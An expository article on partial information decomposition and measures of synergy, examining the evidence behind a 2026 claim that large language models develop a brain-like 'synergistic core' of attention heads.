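# Information-theoretic synergy as a measure of functional subnetworks in neural networks

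## The claim and the background it needs

In information theory, synergy is information that can be obtained only by observing several parts of a system together. For example, the images from both eyes together contain the three-dimensional layout of a scene, which neither image contains alone. Neuroscientists have used measures of synergy to map the human brain. Since January 2026, researchers have applied the same measures to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, to look for groups of components that work together.

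Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, claim that a language model develops a "synergistic core" during training. The core is a set of components, mostly in the middle of the network, whose interactions are more synergistic than redundant (redundant information is what each part carries by itself). They call the rest of the network the redundant periphery. The term and much of the method come from brain-imaging work by Andrea Luppi and colleagues (2022), and Luppi also co-wrote the 2026 paper. As "drives" in the title implies, the claim is also causal. The team holds that the model's behaviour depends especially on the core, that training the core improves the model most, and that synergy is the reason for both.

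### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81 bits, since anyone who bets on heads is usually right. Mutual information is how much, in bits, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

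$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$.

Suppose a researcher records whether one component of a language model has high or low activity as the model produces 800 outputs, each a word or a number. Activity is high for 300 numbers and 100 words, and low for 300 words and 100 numbers. Half the outputs are numbers, so without knowing the activity, the uncertainty about the type of output is 1 bit. The chance of a number is three in four when activity is high and one in four when it is low, so knowing the activity leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty in either case. The mutual information between activity and output type is the reduction in uncertainty, 0.19 bits. It would be zero if all four combinations were equally common, and 1 bit if activity were high for every number and low for every word.

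Mutual information is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero only when the two variables are independent. It does not show why they depend on each other. It would be 0.19 bits whether the component helped produce numbers or the topic of the conversation affected both the component and the numbers.

The amounts of information in individual components also do not always sum to the amount they carry together. Two components that are exact copies each carry the same 0.19 bits, so adding them counts that information twice. Other pairs carry more together than the sum of their separate amounts. Partial information decomposition (PID) addresses this by splitting the joint amount into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

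### Inside a language model

The models in question are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a feed-forward block and an attention block made up of several attention heads working in parallel. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the running vector at each position, the "residual stream", as a shared channel: every head and feed-forward block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Because these outputs are added to the stream, a head can affect any later component, however many layers away. Two heads in the same layer take the same input and cannot affect each other within that pass.

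Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head has one set of weights that determines which positions it draws on and another that determines what it copies. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Newer models have more heads. Li and Subramani's models range from 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) to 1,188 (Qwen3 4B), counting both heads and feed-forward blocks.

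Feed-forward blocks process each position separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, these blocks are divided into many "experts", and a trained router sends each token to only a few of them (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). The synergy study includes one such model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It has 27 layers, and every layer but the first has 64 routed experts, of which 6 process any given token, plus 2 shared experts (*Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, 2025). Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use experts as the units for this model and attention heads for all the others, so their analysis of the other models leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of the weights.

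A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text, and runs again. Each attention head is active once per step at the newest position, so its activity over a response forms a time series, much like the signal from one region in a brain scan. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat each generation step as one unit of time. They note that this is a choice, because a brain has a natural time, whereas time in a transformer can be defined in several ways.

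### Ablation

Researchers test what a component does by ablation, which means disabling or corrupting it and seeing how the model's output changes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for this work, lists three replacements for the component's output: zero, its mean, or a resampled value. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset, so they used the mean instead. Mean ablation removes the part of the output that varies across a reference set of inputs and keeps the part that stays the same.

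Removing even a random set of components reduces a model's capacity and should do some damage, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with a random one of the same size and mix of component types. Ablation can also make a useful component look unnecessary, because others may compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that perform a function only when the usual heads are disabled.

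### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model questions with worked answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, as

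$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

averaged over the dataset. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token of the answer, given everything before it. Every token supplies a correction.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The synergy study uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer each question several times and compares the scores within the group. The advantage of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from it, is

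$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If two answers out of eight are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the rewards do not differ and the group gives no direction.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning because they associate the first with generalisation and the second with memorisation. That view comes from Chu and colleagues (2025). *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues established it on synthetic tasks with fairly short training.

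The contrast now looks less clear. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per question did worse. But reinforcement learning had used eight answers per question. When Hou and colleagues matched the total number of answers, including wrong ones (about 138,000 examples), supervised fine-tuning generalised about as well as reinforcement learning, and better with a good mixture of sources. A gap between the two methods may therefore come from differences in their training data.

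### Three ways to find a functional subnetwork

A functional subnetwork is a set of components within a larger network that work together on something, whether or not the architecture marks them off. (The word has another use. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, mean by it the 5 to 30 percent of weights that reinforcement learning changes, which they find scattered across nearly all of a model's weight matrices.)

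One way to find such a set is to compare activity on tasks that do and don't use it. Brain researchers scan people as they read stories that require some ability and closely matched stories that don't, then keep the regions that respond only to the first kind. For reasoning about other minds, a standard contrast pairs stories about a person with a false belief and stories about pictures containing false information. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to language models in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using a t-test to compare each unit's activity under the two conditions.

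In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by their estimated causal contribution rather than their raw activity. They selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. These sets overlapped by 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain (language, or formal, social or physical reasoning) and by 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Ablating one task's neurons cut accuracy by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains.

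Whole heads and feed-forward blocks divide less cleanly by task. Li and Subramani found that ablating the components that matter for a task reduced performance on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's components did (5.4 points with a different method of choosing components). A head's role can also change with the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models identical facts about a small graph and changed only the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, this more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and reversed the sign of its influence on another. A fixed label such as "arithmetic head" is therefore already questionable at the level of heads, where most of the synergy study's analysis takes place.

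A second way to identify a subnetwork is by the algorithm it carries out. A circuit is a small set of connected model components that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues found the best-known example in GPT-2 small, which continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice and copy the remaining one. They then tested whether the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model, whether it contains everything the model uses for the task, and whether it contains anything superfluous. It did well overall but failed the hardest of these tests. A circuit explains a great deal about the behaviour chosen for study, but only about that behaviour.

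The synergistic core belongs to a third family of methods, which pick out components by the statistics of how they interact. Older methods in this family look for components that activate together. *FNF* (2026), for example, treats neuron activity like brain-scan data and uses independent component analysis, a technique for separating overlapping signals, to find sets of neurons that are consistently active at the same time. Components that always rise and fall together tend to carry the same information, so these methods tend to favour redundancy. A search for synergy favours pairs whose joint state provides information that neither member's state provides alone.

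Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call their approach "top-down", as a complement to the "bottom-up" study of circuits. It covers the whole model at once and doesn't require choosing a behaviour or writing matched inputs first. But it ranks heads without describing the algorithm they carry out, and the ranking is based on recorded activity, which cannot by itself establish that one head affects another. The approach also depends on the choice of parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure (the added definition that determines how much of the information counts as shared). Riedl and Rosas (2026), who favour the approach, say in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the theory does not fix these choices.

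### The argument in four premises

Riedl and Rosas describe a ladder of evidence for claims about synergy: detection, localization, causal identification, control and prediction. The argument for a synergistic core involves the first four levels, and each level needs its own premise.

1. **The measure detects real interaction between components.** A high synergy score for two heads has to mean that the model combines what they carry. A short recording, a prompt that moves both heads or a convenient choice of formula could also produce one.
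2. **The units it ranks highest form a learned and distinct set.** Training, and not the architecture alone, has to produce the pattern. The set also has to be more than the top slice of a smooth ranking, since any ranking has a top.
3. **Disabling them harms the model more because they are synergistic.** The theoretical reason to expect this is that redundant information survives the loss of one carrier, while synergistic information can vanish with a single missing part. That is a point about information, though, and the model suffers only if it was using the information it lost.
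4. **Training them helps more for the same reason.** Here the comparison is between updating only the synergistic heads and updating an equal number of others. An advantage for the synergistic heads would support the claim only if it comes from their synergy, and not from something else about them, such as their depth in the network.

The last two claims depend on the word "because". Heads near the middle of a network may differ from the rest in many ways, and ablating or training them changes the effect of all those differences at once. Riedl and Rosas already describe the core as "causally necessary" for abilities that require integration. Rosas also co-wrote the original study.

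The premises can fail separately. If the measure turned out to track something other than interaction, removing the heads it ranks highest might still harm performance most, and the ranking might still help an engineer decide what to train or prune. But synergy would not explain why the ranking was useful.

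## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The meaning of a high synergy score for two attention heads depends on how the decomposition defines redundant, unique and synergistic information, and the definition leaves one quantity undetermined.

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition, which splits up the information that several sources carry about one target. In the paper's neuroscience example, the sources are neurons' responses and the target is the stimulus. In a language model, the sources could be the activity of two attention heads and the target could be the next token.

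For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, the information has four parts:

- Redundancy, $R$, is information about the target that each source carries by itself.
- The unique information of the first source, $U_1$, is what $X_1$ carries and $X_2$ does not.
- The unique information of the second source, $U_2$, is what $X_2$ carries and $X_1$ does not.
- Synergy, $S$, is information about the target available only from the two sources taken together.

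### Three equations for four unknowns

Three mutual informations constrain the four parts:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

The information $X_1$ alone carries about the target is either also in $X_2$ or not, which gives the first equation. The second follows in the same way. The third equation adds up all the information the two sources together carry about the target.

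Standard information theory gives the three left-hand sides but no fourth equation to determine the four parts. Suppose each source carries 1 bit about the target and the two together carry 2 bits. The equations then hold with $U_1 = U_2 = 1$ and no redundancy or synergy, with $R = S = 1$ and no unique information, or with all four parts equal to half a bit. In general, the equations still hold if $R$ and $S$ each increase by $d$ while $U_1$ and $U_2$ each decrease by $d$.

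What the equations lack is any record of whether the sources carry the same information. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, point out that two sources can each carry one bit about a target and yet specify different bits of it. The redundancy measure settles how much of the information is the same, and once it fixes $R$, the other three parts follow by subtraction. (A definition of unique information or of synergy would do equally well, since any one part determines the rest.)

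If no part may be negative, the equations limit the possible values of $R$. It cannot exceed the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$, or one source's unique information would be negative. It also cannot be less than $I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y)$, or synergy would be negative. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) use this range to compare redundancy measures in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*. In some systems the upper and lower limits are equal, so every measure with nonnegative parts gives the same $R$.

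### Cases with only one answer

Let the target be a fair coin flip and let both sources be copies of it. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and so do the two together. Redundancy can be at most 1 bit and at least $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit, so it is exactly 1 bit, and the unique and synergistic information are zero.

Now let $X_1$ be a copy of the coin and $X_2$ an unrelated coin. $X_2$ carries no information about the target, so redundancy is zero and the whole bit is unique to $X_1$.

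The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or (XOR). The sources are two independent fair coins, written as 0 or 1, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only $X_1$ leaves even odds on the target, because $X_2$ is as likely to match as to differ. The same holds for knowing only $X_2$. Each source alone therefore carries zero bits about the target, which forces $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ to zero. The two together determine the target, so the full bit is synergy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare this kind of information to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it, where neither conveys the message without the other.

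In XOR, any of the three variables can serve as the target, since each is the XOR of the other two, but the choice of target usually matters. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, the target is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The first source indicates whether it is 2, and the second whether it is 1. With their redundancy measure, the sources have a third of a bit of synergy about the target. If the first source and the target swap roles, the synergy is zero, because the original target alone determines the first source. A synergy score for two heads is therefore always relative to a target, and a different target can give a different score for the same activity.

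### Co-information and what a zero can hide

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third removes the unique parts:

$$I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y) = (2R + U_1 + U_2) - (R + U_1 + U_2 + S) = R - S.$$

This quantity is the co-information. It is +1 bit for two copies and −1 bit for XOR. Williams and Beer use the opposite sign and call it interaction information. Its advantage is that it can be computed without a redundancy measure. If the co-information of two heads and a target is −0.3 bits, every nonnegative decomposition must contain at least 0.3 bits of synergy. Co-information is also the same whichever of the three variables is the target, although $R$ and $S$ may each change.

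The drawback of co-information is that redundancy and synergy can cancel. Griffith and Koch show this with a system they call RdnXor. Each source consists of a letter and a digit. Both sources share the letter, which is a fair coin toss, while their digits are independent coin tosses. The target consists of the shared letter and the XOR of the two digits. Each source alone gives the letter, which is 1 bit, and both together give the letter and the XOR, which is 2 bits. The co-information is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, although the system has a full bit of redundancy and a full bit of synergy. Every state of the target has one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, so the zero doesn't come from averaging over states where one or the other dominates.

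A much simpler system gives the same three mutual informations. Let the target be a pair of independent fair coin flips, with $X_1$ a copy of the first and $X_2$ a copy of the second. Intuitively, each source provides one bit of unique information and there is no synergy, but some redundancy measures, including Williams and Beer's, give a different decomposition.

| System | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ | Co-information |
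|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| One informative source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Two private bits (intuitive answer) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RdnXor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Examining the full joint distribution instead of three numbers distinguishes the last two systems. Van Santen and colleagues construct the most random distribution that preserves every pairwise relation among the two sources and the target. For RdnXor, this distribution keeps the shared letter but loses the XOR rule, so its co-information is +1 bit. The real system has one more bit of structure, which involves all three variables at once, and subtracting it gives the observed co-information of zero. For the two private bits, both components are zero. This split needs no redundancy measure, but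 its three-way component is not the same as synergy, because pairwise relations can also produce synergy.

### The redundancy lattice

With three sources, information can be available in more complicated ways. For example, the same information can come either from $X_3$ alone or from $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. Williams and Beer write this as {3}{12}, where each pair of braces holds one group of sources. Their general decomposition takes four steps.

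1. List every group of sources. For three sources there are seven: 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 23 and 123.
2. List every collection of groups in which no group contains another. A collection such as {1}{12} is unnecessary, because anything $X_1$ provides, $X_1$ and $X_2$ together provide as well.
3. For each collection, find how much information about the target all of its groups have in common. For a single group this is the ordinary mutual information. For the rest it takes a redundancy measure.
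4. Order the collections by how easily an observer could get at the information, and subtract from each one the parts already assigned to the collections below it.

The redundancy lattice orders collections of groups of sources. One collection lies below another if every group in the upper collection contains some group from the lower one. The bottom of the lattice represents the information that each source provides on its own, and the top represents everything the sources provide together.

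The subtraction in the last step is called Möbius inversion. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (Jansma, Mediano and Rosas, 2024) describes it as a discrete derivative. A rain gauge that is never emptied shows a running total, and subtracting yesterday's reading from today's gives the rain that fell in between. Subtraction on the lattice works the same way, except that the lattice branches, so several collections may lie directly below a given one.

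RdnXor has two sources, so there are only four collections. The bottom one, {1}{2}, is the only one whose total requires a redundancy measure. Its total is 1 bit and nothing lies below it, so redundancy is 1 bit. The totals for {1} and {2} are also 1 bit each, and subtracting the redundancy leaves no unique information in either. At the top, {12} has a total of 2 bits, and subtracting $1 + 0 + 0$ leaves 1 bit of synergy.

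Three sources give 18 terms, which Griffith and Koch sort by whether a single source carries the information. Seven are redundant, three are unique and eight are synergistic. Two of their variations on XOR illustrate the additional terms. In the first, a third source is a copy of $X_1$, so the target bit is available from $X_1$ with $X_2$ and also from $X_3$ with $X_2$. It belongs to {12}{23} and is still one bit of synergy. In the second, the third source is a copy of the target. The bit then belongs to {3}{12} and no longer counts as synergy, because $X_3$ provides it by itself. Whether the information in a pair of heads is synergistic can therefore depend on which other heads the analysis includes.

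The number of terms in the decomposition is 4 for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five, and it exceeds $5 \times 10^{22}$ for eight. Jansma and colleagues found a formula that avoids building the lattice and solving its equations one by one, and used it to decompose the information that five frequency bands of brain activity carry about the brain's functional organisation. Riedl and Rosas still consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables, and even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads.

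Some obstacles would remain even with more computing power. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that a two-source decomposition with a clear interpretation in terms of decision-making cannot be extended to the full lattice without some terms becoming negative.

### Shortcuts for large networks

Researchers who study large networks therefore calculate less than the full decomposition of the whole network. Riedl and Rosas list four options: selected terms, reduced decompositions whose size grows in proportion to the number of sources, full decompositions of small subsets, and single-number summaries.

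The synergy study of language models uses pairs of sources. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would form 10,296 pairs, each with only four parts to calculate if there is one target. However, analyzing only pairs can miss synergy among larger groups. In three-way parity, for example, the sources are three independent fair coins, and the target is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two coins carry zero bits about the target because the third coin decides it. All four parts of every two-source decomposition are therefore zero, even though the three coins together carry one bit.

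Measuring only pairs misses the three-way synergy entirely only when the coins are fair. If the third coin is 0 three times in four, the first two together predict the target correctly three times in four and have 0.19 bits of synergy about it, so pairs therefore capture a fraction of the three-way effect. Activity in a real network is unlikely to be perfectly balanced, so low pairwise synergy is some, but not strong, evidence against larger synergies.

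Pairwise scores can also overstate synergy. In the XOR system with a copied source, $X_2$ has one bit of synergy with $X_1$ and one with $X_3$, for a total of two bits in a system that carries only one. $X_2$ averages 1 bit over its two pairs, while $X_1$ and $X_3$ average half a bit each. $X_2$ ranks first partly because its partners duplicate each other. If the third source is instead a copy of the target, $X_1$ and $X_2$ still score a full bit as a pair, even though $X_3$ alone determines the target.

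Measuring synergy in triplets of attention heads would detect three-way parity but miss four-way parity. GPT-2 small has 487,344 such triplets and more than 17 million groups of four.

Co-information can summarise a larger system in a single number, but its sign no longer reliably distinguishes synergy from redundancy. Williams and Beer calculate it for three-way parity, which is purely synergistic, and for three copies of a bit, which is purely redundant. Both values equal +1 bit because the four-variable formula adds the highest-order redundancy to the highest-order synergy.

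Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed the O-information to avoid this problem. For $n$ variables, with no distinction between sources and target, it is

$$\Omega = \underbrace{\sum_{j} H(X_j) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n)}_{\text{total correlation}} - \underbrace{\Big[H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_{j} H(X_j \mid \text{all others})\Big]}_{\text{dual total correlation}}.$$

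The total correlation is the sum of the variables' individual uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. It is large when one variable determines many others. The dual total correlation is the part of the joint uncertainty that more than one variable shares. The O-information, $\Omega$, is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation. For four copies of a fair coin, the total correlation is 3 bits and the dual total correlation is 1 bit, so $\Omega = +2$ bits. For three independent fair coins and their parity, the total correlation is 1 bit and the dual total correlation is 3 bits, so $\Omega = -2$ bits. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy dominates. For three variables, the O-information equals the co-information.

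The O-information requires only $2n + 1$ entropies, a number that grows linearly with the size of the system, but it measures only the net balance between redundancy and synergy. Rosas and colleagues prove that the values of independent subsystems add up, so a redundant group of heads and a synergistic group elsewhere can cancel to zero. A system of separate interacting pairs, which has no higher-order structure, also scores zero. Because the measure has no target variable, a strongly negative value does not show that the synergy concerns information needed for the model's task.

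The redundancy–synergy index, an older summary, does have a target. It adds up the information each source carries about the target separately and subtracts the information they carry together. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) proves that the index and the O-information are equal for three variables and generally differ for more. In a three-source extension of RdnXor, for example, all the sources share a letter, each has its own digit, and the target is the letter and the parity of the digits. The O-information is $2 - 2 = 0$, while the index is $3 - 2 = +1$ bit because it counts the shared letter three times. The system has one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, but only the O-information indicates a balance; the index indicates net redundancy.

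### Correlation, nonlinearity and performance

Synergy is distinct from correlation between the sources. The two inputs to XOR are independent and fully synergistic, while two copies of the same source are perfectly correlated and have no synergy. But more correlation does not always mean less synergy. In an example from Van Santen and colleagues with normally distributed variables, the sources have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with the target. Synergy exceeds redundancy when the correlation between the sources is below 0.14 or above 0.90. Above 0.90, the sources are nearly identical, and the small difference between them becomes informative.

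Synergy also does not require a nonlinear response, although XOR gives that impression. If the target is the sum of two sources and noise, all three independent and normally distributed with the same variance, each source carries 0.29 bits about the target and the two together carry 0.79. The co-information is therefore −0.21 bits, so there must be at least 0.21 bits of synergy. It arises because knowing one source removes some of the variation that obscured the other's contribution. Heads in a transformer add their outputs to a shared stream, so some synergy could come from addition alone. Net synergy is not rare in linear systems. Van Santen and colleagues found it in 62 percent of cases when they drew the correlations among three normally distributed variables at random. A nonlinear response can also occur without synergy, as when the target is the square of a single source and no second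 source is involved.

The sum also shows why synergy does not establish that three or more components interact through a special joint mechanism. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, distinguishes the mechanism that governs a system from the statistical dependence it produces, and argues that observation cannot uniquely identify the mechanism without further assumptions, sufficiently detailed dynamics or interventions. The mechanism and the dependence are often related. In simulated systems of five magnetic spins with random couplings, Rosas and colleagues found that the O-information was usually near zero with pairwise couplings and became negative as they added couplings among larger groups. But an average over random systems is weak evidence about the mechanism in any particular one.

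AI researchers often use "synergy" for a performance gain when parts work together. Riedl and Rosas cite groups of agents that outperform independent ones and people who do better with an AI system than without it. Such gains can come from any of the four parts of the information decomposition. Someone guessing how two fair coins landed is right a quarter of the time with no information, half the time after seeing one coin, and always after seeing both. Seeing the second coin doubles accuracy, even though on the intuitive reading each coin provides only one bit of unique information. Redundant sources can also improve performance. For example, three detectors might each report a fair coin flip correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. For any two of them the co-information is +0.32 bits, so redundancy exceeds synergy, but a majority vote of all three is right 97.2 percent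 of the time.

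## Why measures of synergy disagree

A two-source decomposition has three equations and four unknowns, and a redundancy measure supplies the missing equation. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on the best one. Five measures are enough to show where the disagreement comes from. One is minimum mutual information, which the synergy study of language models uses.

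In the formulas below, $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the information each source carries about the target, and $I_{12}$ is the information they carry about it together. The co-information, $C = I_1 + I_2 - I_{12}$, equals redundancy minus synergy.

### Five definitions of redundancy

Minimum mutual information (MMI) has the simplest formula:

$$R_{\text{MMI}} = \min(I_1, I_2).$$

The minimum mutual information (MMI) measure counts all the information the weaker source carries about the target as shared with the stronger source. The weaker source therefore never has unique information, and synergy is whatever it adds about the target once the stronger source is known.

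Williams and Beer's original measure, $I_{\min}$, makes the same comparison separately for each value of the target and then averages:

$$R_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(X_i; Y{=}y), \qquad I(X_i;Y{=}y) = \sum_x p(x\mid y)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

The second formula defines the specific information of a source, which is large if the source tends to make $y$ look more likely when $y$ is the true value. The two measures differ when each source is good at detecting a different value. In Williams and Beer's three-valued example, one source indicates whether the target is 2 and the other whether it is 1. Each source carries 0.92 bits, so the redundancy is 0.92 bits under MMI. It is 0.58 bits under $I_{\min}$, because for every target value at least one source provides only that much. The synergy is 0.67 bits under MMI and 0.33 under $I_{\min}$.

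BROJA takes its name from the initials of its authors, Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay. They assumed that a source's unique information depends only on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. Let $\Delta_P$ be the set of all joint distributions $Q$ that keep both source–target relations and may change everything else. Then

$$R_{\text{BROJA}} = \max_{Q\in\Delta_P} C_Q.$$

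A source has no unique information exactly when someone with the other source could imitate it by adding noise. That person could then make any decision about the target at least as well as someone with the first source.

$I_{\text{dep}}$, where "dep" stands for dependency constraints, compares the real system with two simplified ones:

$$R_{\text{dep}} = \max\{C^{(2)},\; I_{\text{CI}}(X_1;X_2)\}.$$

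$C^{(2)}$ is the co-information of the most random distribution that preserves all three pairwise relations. $I_{\text{CI}}(X_1;X_2)$ is the information the sources would carry about each other if the target were the only link between them.

Hi-Fi began as a method for scoring how much each input matters to a prediction (a later variant, Stochastic Hi-Fi, intervenes on a model's components). Its information-theoretic version asks how the dependence between one source and the target changes once the other source is known. A fall counts as redundancy and a rise as synergy, so for two sources

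$$R_{\text{HF}} = \max(0, C), \qquad S_{\text{HF}} = \max(0, -C).$$

Under Hi-Fi, a pair of sources never has both redundancy and synergy.

### The segment of possible answers

In November 2026, Van Santen and colleagues put these measures on a single line. For any two sources and target, they write every decomposition with nonnegative parts as

$$R = \max(0,C) + \delta, \quad S = \max(0,-C)+\delta, \quad U_i = I_i - \max(0,C) - \delta,$$

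where the overlap $\delta$ lies between 0 and $\delta_{\max} = \min(I_1,I_2) - \max(0,C)$. A larger overlap means more redundancy and synergy and less unique information. Goodwell and Kumar had identified the two ends of the segment in 2017. Hi-Fi is the end with $\delta = 0$ and the least synergy, and MMI is the end with $\delta = \delta_{\max}$ and the most.

The other measures fall in between in a fixed order. $I_{\text{dep}}$ never gives less synergy than Hi-Fi, BROJA never less than $I_{\text{dep}}$, and $I_{\min}$ never less than BROJA. Van Santen and colleagues explain most of this order by showing that Hi-Fi, $I_{\text{dep}}$, BROJA and MMI each take the largest net redundancy over some set of distributions that resemble the real one. For Hi-Fi, the set contains only the real distribution. For MMI, it contains every distribution with the same $I_1$ and $I_2$, regardless of how the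 sources relate to each other. Allowing looser resemblance can increase redundancy, and since $R - S$ is fixed, synergy increases by the same amount.

Among nonnegative measures, MMI always gives the highest value for synergy. It can look cautious because it assigns as much as possible to redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues cite a contrary suggestion, from a preprint on psychiatric symptoms, that MMI may underestimate synergy.

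MMI and Hi-Fi can give very different amounts of synergy. Van Santen and colleagues simulated 599 systems in which two binary inputs had purely additive effects on the log-odds of a binary target. MMI gave noticeable synergy (more than 1 percent of the total information) in 86 percent of the systems. In 46 percent of the systems, it did so even though there was no net synergy. Over the whole set, 68 percent of MMI's synergy was overlap, which Hi-Fi counts as unique information.

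### The AND gate

Let the sources be two independent fair coins and let the target be 1 only if both coins are 1. The target is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If the first coin is 0, the target must be 0. If the first coin is 1, the target is as uncertain as a fair coin. Knowing one source therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, which gives

$$I_1 = I_2 = 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311, \qquad I_{12} = 0.811, \qquad C = -0.189.$$

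Redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and synergy anything from 0.189 to 0.5.

Under Hi-Fi, redundancy is zero, each source has 0.311 bits of unique information, and synergy is 0.189 bits.

For $I_{\text{dep}}$, the three pairwise relations already determine the whole system. The target is 1 in a quarter of cases, and both coins must then be 1. Both coins are 1 in only a quarter of all cases, so the target is never 0 when both coins are 1. Hence $C^{(2)} = C = -0.189$. In the other simplified system, where the target is the only link between the coins, the coins match two-thirds of the time and carry 0.082 bits about each other. Redundancy is the larger of the two values, 0.082 bits, so synergy is $0.082 + 0.189 = 0.270$ bits.

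BROJA allows the relation between the coins to change as long as each coin keeps its own relation to the target. When the target is 0, each coin is 1 a third of the time. The real coins are never both 1 in that case, but a hypothetical pair could always match. Those coins would be copies of each other, so BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, the maximum possible, and 0.5 bits of synergy. MMI gives the same result because $I_1 = I_2 = 0.311$, and $I_{\min}$ does too because the two coins have equal specific information about each target value.

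The highest synergy is more than two and a half times the lowest, even though every probability is known exactly. The measures differ on whether the 0.311 bits in one coin are "the same" information as the 0.311 bits in the other. Van Santen and colleagues consider both ends of the segment defensible here.

### What counts as the same information

In the system with two private bits, known as the two-bit copy, each source is one of two independent coins and the target is the pair. Its co-information is zero. MMI and $I_{\min}$ both give one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, even though the coins are independent. BROJA gives zero for both, because the two source–target distributions determine the full joint distribution and leave no alternatives to optimize over. $I_{\text{dep}}$ and Hi-Fi also give zero for both.

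Harder, Salge and Polani used this case in 2013 to argue that $I_{\min}$ can count information as redundant just because two sources provide the same amount of it, even when the information itself is different. They proposed the identity property, which says that if the target is just the two sources side by side, their redundancy should equal the information they carry about each other. For independent coins, this is zero.

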